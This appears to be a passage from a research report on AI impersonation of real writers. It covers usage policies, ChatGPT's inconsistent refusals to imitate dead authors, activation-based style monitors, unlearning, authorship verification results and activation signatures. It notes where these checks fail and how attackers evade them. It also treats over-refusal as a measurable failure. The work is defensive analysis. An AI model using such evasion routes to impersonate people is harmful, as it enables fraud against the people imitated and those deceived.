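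Comparing a model before and after refusal training would test whether the training removes the knowledge. If the model stops naming volunteers but $G$ rises by about as much as the accuracy of its answers falls, the information is still there, and access to the activations would undo the protection. If $G$ stays near zero while the answers get worse, the training has probably removed the information or made it much harder to read, although a better method might still find it.

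The researchers could also withhold the volunteers' known texts, so that the model has only what it learned about them in training. Word counts can't be used to identify anyone without known texts to compare, so this is where activations are most likely to add information. The researchers could use a natural language autoencoder to guess names from the activations and compare its guesses with the model's own. Giving a second language model only the autoencoder's description of the topic would show how many of the correct names could be guessed from the topic alone.

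An open model would be easiest to start with, but if it can identify almost no writers, finding no gain would be weak evidence about stronger models. The most important test would use a model as capable as Fable 5.2, and only that model's developer or an outside evaluator with access to its activations could run it.

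## Refusing and detecting impersonation

Impersonation means producing text meant to pass as the work of a particular real person without that person's consent. It is much older than language models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites the criminal cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. A model that can imitate people makes this easier. The company that runs the model can try to prevent impersonation when a user requests it or while the model generates the text. After that, whoever receives the text has to detect it.

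### Impersonation and other kinds of imitation

Most imitation is harmless, and the definition separates impersonation from it by two questions.

| Kind of writing | Is it meant to pass as the person's own work? | Does the person consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Yes | No |
| Parody | No, readers should see the joke | Usually not |
| Homage | No, the imitator signs it | Usually not |
| Ghostwriting | Yes | Yes |
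| Help with one's own voice | Yes | Yes, the person is the user |

Refusing and detecting impersonation both depend on knowing who asked for the text, who will receive it and what the recipient will believe. An email in a finance director's usual style might read, "Can you get the Hendry invoice paid before lunch? Will explain later." The words alone don't show whether the director's assistant drafted it on request, a fraudster sent it, or a trainer wrote it to teach staff about fraud. A label such as "parody" helps, but people can remove it before they send the text. The user can also lie, since "Here are some of my emails, write another one like them" is the same request whether or not the emails are the user's own.

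Using a person's name can also cause trouble when nobody pretends the person wrote anything. In March 2026, Grammarly disabled a feature that offered feedback "inspired by" writers such as Stephen King, according to BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool*. The writers had not agreed to it, and some sued. The dispute was mainly about consent to use a name, so a rule against deceptive text might not have covered it.

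### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using the company's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", but don't define impersonation. A separate rule forbids using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Its examples are a photorealistic image and a voice, so it's unclear whether a writing style counts as likeness.

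Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans impersonating real people to "falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", with an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. It also bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet.

Ghostwriting is an awkward case for rules against impersonation, since a ghostwritten speech also misleads its audience about who wrote it. On its help page about political campaigns, OpenAI allows campaigns to use its tools to draft remarks that a person will deliver, but its rules on impersonation still apply.

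Neither company's usage policy has a rule on imitating a living author's style, but ChatGPT began to refuse such requests. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots, based on 35 responses, that the research outlet No Latency published on 15 July. Asked to imitate living authors, ChatGPT and Perplexity refused, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats about originality, and Gemini complied without them. ChatGPT still imitated dead authors then, but by 27 July it was refusing those requests too when Ars Technica tried them. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* and Hajdari (2026) reported the same change.

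ChatGPT told Engadget that it could not closely imitate Agatha Christie because her works were still in copyright. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had changed its restriction from living authors to authors whose work is in copyright. But Ars Technica's examples included Charles Dickens, who died in 1870, so either the restriction is different or ChatGPT applies it inconsistently. OpenAI had published no rule that would settle this. The version of its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave) in force that July had no rule on imitating authors in text. OpenAI has since replaced that version, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so its current position may differ.

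### Would a chatbot refuse an impersonator?

The audit covered only about seven responses per chatbot, and the refusals seem designed to avoid copyright disputes over famous authors. Someone trying to pose as a colleague or relative would paste in a few of that person's messages and wouldn't need to give a name.

Gupta and Ishihara gave models three Amazon reviews by an ordinary reviewer and asked for another in the same style. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each produced 400 imitations. The researchers left out Perplexity because it repeatedly refused. The six models date from January 2026 or earlier, before the change to ChatGPT, and a product review is a fairly innocent request.

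A better test would give a chatbot the same samples and the same task with different explanations:

- The samples are the user's own emails.
- They are the user's manager's emails, and the manager has asked for a draft.
- The user wants a parody for the manager's leaving party.
- The user wants the accounts team to believe that the manager sent the message.

A good chatbot would help with the first three requests and refuse the last. Researchers should report both how often a chatbot wrongly refuses and how often it wrongly helps, because one that refused all four requests would look perfectly safe in a test that included only the last. Even a chatbot that handled all four correctly would stop only people who admit what they are doing, since anyone else can claim that the emails are their own.

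### Watching for a style during generation

A company could also monitor the model's activations as it writes. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues did this for character traits such as sycophancy in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They had a language model write instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, then collected answers given under both kinds of instruction. The difference in average activations between answers with and without the trait gave a direction for that trait, much like a style vector.

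They then measured how far the activations at the last token of a prompt lay along this direction, before the model had written anything. This measurement correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Most of that correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind.

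For a named person, the monitor would use that person's style vector $v$ and average over the $T$ tokens written so far:

$$m=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(h_t-\bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation vector for token $t$ and $\bar h$ is the average for ordinary output. If $v$ is (3, 4) and $h_t - \bar h$ is (1, 2), the token's score is (3 + 8) / 5 = 2.2. The company would pause or review any text whose score passed a threshold.

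Nobody seems to have published a test of such a monitor on a named person. It would probably have a high rate of false alarms. The style vectors in existing studies mostly come from comparing a person's texts with AI text, so a monitor built on one might respond to any output that sounds less like a chatbot. It might also fail on new kinds of text, as probes for AI writing did. It would respond just as strongly when the person was using the model to draft their own emails.

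False alarms would also increase with the number of people protected. If each person's monitor wrongly responded to 1% of texts, then with 1,000 protected people an ordinary text would set off ten monitors on average. To keep the total to one false alarm per 100 texts, each monitor could respond wrongly to only about one text in 100,000. The company would also need writing samples from everyone it wanted to protect, and private individuals, who are likely targets for fraud, may not want to provide them.

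To test the monitor, researchers could have a model write four sets of emails on the same topics: one imitating the protected person, one imitating someone with similar writing habits, one in a casual style, and one with no style instruction. The monitor is useful only if it flags the first set and none of the others. Researchers should also compare it with an authorship embedding of the finished email. The company already has that text, so monitoring activations is worthwhile only if it gives an earlier or more accurate warning.

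### Removing a style from the model

Unlearning means training a model further so that it loses particular knowledge. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the content of the Harry Potter books, such as characters and plots, rather than J. K. Rowling's style. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues targeted the styles of individual artists in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), but in a model that generates images. No one seems to have published an attempt to remove one writer's prose style from a language model.

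Unlearning an author's style would probably be harder than unlearning a plot. A style is largely made up of habits that many writers share, such as short sentences or a fondness for semicolons, and a model can't unlearn those without becoming worse at writing. A more realistic goal is to break the link between a name and a set of habits, so that "write like Stephen King" no longer produces anything distinctive. The model could still copy the habits from a few pages pasted into the prompt. Unlearning would therefore do little against an impersonator who has samples of the victim's writing, which is probably the usual case when the victim is a private person.

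### Checking a text against the person it claims to come from

Readers can't be relied on to detect impersonation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three chatbots to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that when the chatbots had only instructions, experts preferred the human imitations, though many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. Once the chatbots had further training on an author's books, experts often preferred the AI imitations too, for both style and quality. Readers who prefer an imitation may not mistake it for the real author's work, but those who find it closer in style than a skilled writer's attempt have little reason to be suspicious.

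Authorship verification software has done better, at least against simple attacks. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* tested imitations that GPT-4o wrote in response to several kinds of prompts. Both neural and non-neural methods could distinguish the imitations from the real author's writing.

Gupta and Ishihara used the authorship embedding LUAR as their verifier. They first measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The distance averaged 0.197 for pairs by the same reviewer and 0.371 for pairs by different reviewers. It separated the two kinds of pairs with an AUC of 0.96, and the best threshold was 0.265. An imitation passed if its distance from the reviews the model had imitated was below that threshold. Each imitation was about a product category those reviews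 didn't cover, so the model could not pass just by repeating their topic.

They also counted sentences that matched the samples exactly. For comparison, they counted matches between two halves of each reviewer's own work and found 58 across all 100 reviewers. The simple prompt asked for an imitation with few further instructions. The detailed prompt described what to look for in the style and strongly warned against copying.

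| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Copied sentences, simple | Copied sentences, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |

Gemini was the only model that passed often, largely by copying, and it also reused sentences with small changes. For example, one reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The researchers measured this kind of reuse by dividing the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number that occur in either, which here is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Before trusting a good style score, anyone who has the person's earlier messages should therefore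 check them for repeated sentences, which an ordinary text search can find.

The other models' failures offer limited reassurance. In most cases, their reviews formed a separate group in the embedding, well away from the human ones. The models may have failed because they sounded like AI rather than because they missed the individual reviewer's habits. If so, a newer model that sounded less like AI could pass more often without getting better at imitating a particular person.

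Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 reviewers, out of 2,144, whose reviews were most consistent, and found that more consistent reviewers were easier to imitate. Success against typical reviewers might therefore be even lower, though consistent reviewers are also easier to verify. The dividing line, on the other hand, made it easier for imitations to pass. These reviewers' own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average, so an imitation could pass at 0.26, about twice as far from the samples as the real person's writing usually was. A separate line for each reviewer would have been stricter.

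More determined attackers do much better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which strategic attacks using open models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. Another obvious attack is to train a model further on the target's writing, which made such a difference to the expert readers. Testing a verifier only on prompted imitations doesn't show how well it would handle either attack.

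### Signatures show which model wrote the text

A company could instead mark everything its model writes. Ardoin and colleagues add a random vector to the model's activations at a middle layer for every token it generates. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 12 of the vector's 4,096 numbers are non-zero, so it disturbs the text very little. To check a text later, they run it through the same model and use a small neural network to look for traces of the vector in the activations. The network's result for each token counts as one vote on whether the text is marked.

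They tested this by giving two copies of a model different vectors and asking which copy had written each text. The table shows F1 scores for whole texts as percentages.

| Model | Answers to questions | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.5 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.3 | 83.8 |

The task became harder with more than two signatures, though accuracy stayed well above guessing. Ardoin and colleagues suggest combining several vectors in one text, so that $N$ vectors could encode $2^N$ different marks, or 1,024 with ten vectors. A company could then in theory give each customer a mark and trace a fraudulent message back to an account, but the experiments don't test this.

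In a separate test of whether a detector could tell marked text from human text, the signature mostly survived automatic paraphrasing. The detector did slightly worse when the human texts were paraphrased too, because some of them then looked marked. In an accusation of impersonation, someone who had run their own writing through a paraphrasing tool could therefore come under suspicion.

A signature identifies the model, or the copy of it, that produced a text. It doesn't show whom the text imitates, because the vector is random. A fraudster's email and one the finance director drafted with the same model would carry the same kind of mark. The check also requires access to the model's activations, so a recipient would have to ask the company to run it. A fraudster can also avoid the signature by using an open model that doesn't add one.

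### Do models imitate the people they recognise?

Gupta and Ishihara tested imitations based on writing samples in the prompt. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a subreddit, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They showed each comment to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. They sorted the 565 accounts by whether Opus had rated them as familiar and whether it had named them from their real comments.

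| Accounts | Number | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and recognised | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar but not recognised | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Recognised but not familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

Knowing of a writer was not enough for Opus to imitate them. It failed with 96% of the accounts it found familiar but could not recognise, and did far better with those it could recognise. This fits Desai and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge a model uses to recognise a writer also lets it write like that person.

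However, the same model wrote and judged the imitations. It could have added a cue that it associates with the username, such as a favourite subject, and then recognised that cue even though people who know the user would not have noticed it. Opus may also tend to name certain prominent members of a subreddit whatever the comment, which would place those members in the "recognised" groups and also make them likely answers for the imitations. Testing Opus on imitations of other people in the same subreddit would show how often it names the target anyway. A different model and readers who know the user's writing should also judge the imitations.

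Recognition and imitation might also be correlated without using the same information inside the model, because a lot of training text by one person would improve both. To test whether they share information, researchers could remove a direction that Opus needs to recognise an account and see whether its imitations of that account get worse while its imitations of other accounts don't.

If identifying and imitating a writer depend on the same knowledge, the people a model can identify from their writing are also those it can imitate without samples. A developer could use the model's familiarity ratings to find these people in advance and handle requests that name them more carefully. Training a model to refuse to name writers would leave its ability to imitate them intact. Unlearning could remove both abilities, but the model would then be less able to detect when a message doesn't sound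 like its supposed author.

That ability is limited. For the 74 accounts in the top row, asking Opus whether a comment sounded like the user would have helped the impersonator. The defender then needs other evidence, such as signs that an AI wrote the text. Frontier models are good at spotting those signs, but detectors sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that Desai and colleagues cite. Many people also use AI to write their own messages, so signs of AI writing are weak evidence of impersonation unless the supposed sender never uses AI this way.

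### Most messages are genuine

Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms if what it looks for is rare, as also happens when matching anonymous accounts. If 100 of 10,000 messages are imitations, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones will flag 90 imitations and 99 genuine messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
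| Genuine messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 189 flags are right, or 48%. If 10 of the 10,000 messages were imitations, about 9 of 109 flags would be right, or 8%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for a check based on style. Gupta and Ishihara measured an AUC of 0.96 on texts of about 700 words. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between them would misclassify roughly one in ten pairs from each class. It would flag about 990 of the 9,900 genuine messages, so even if it caught all 100 imitations, only 9% of its flags would be correct. A short email asking for a payment contains much less evidence than a 700-word text.

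A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same 90% and 1% rates, it would leave 81 imitations and about one genuine message flagged. But two checks of style will often fail on the same messages, such as one the director typed on a phone in a hurry. A second check that doesn't depend on the text is better. Before paying the Hendry invoice, the accounts team could call the director on a number they already have.
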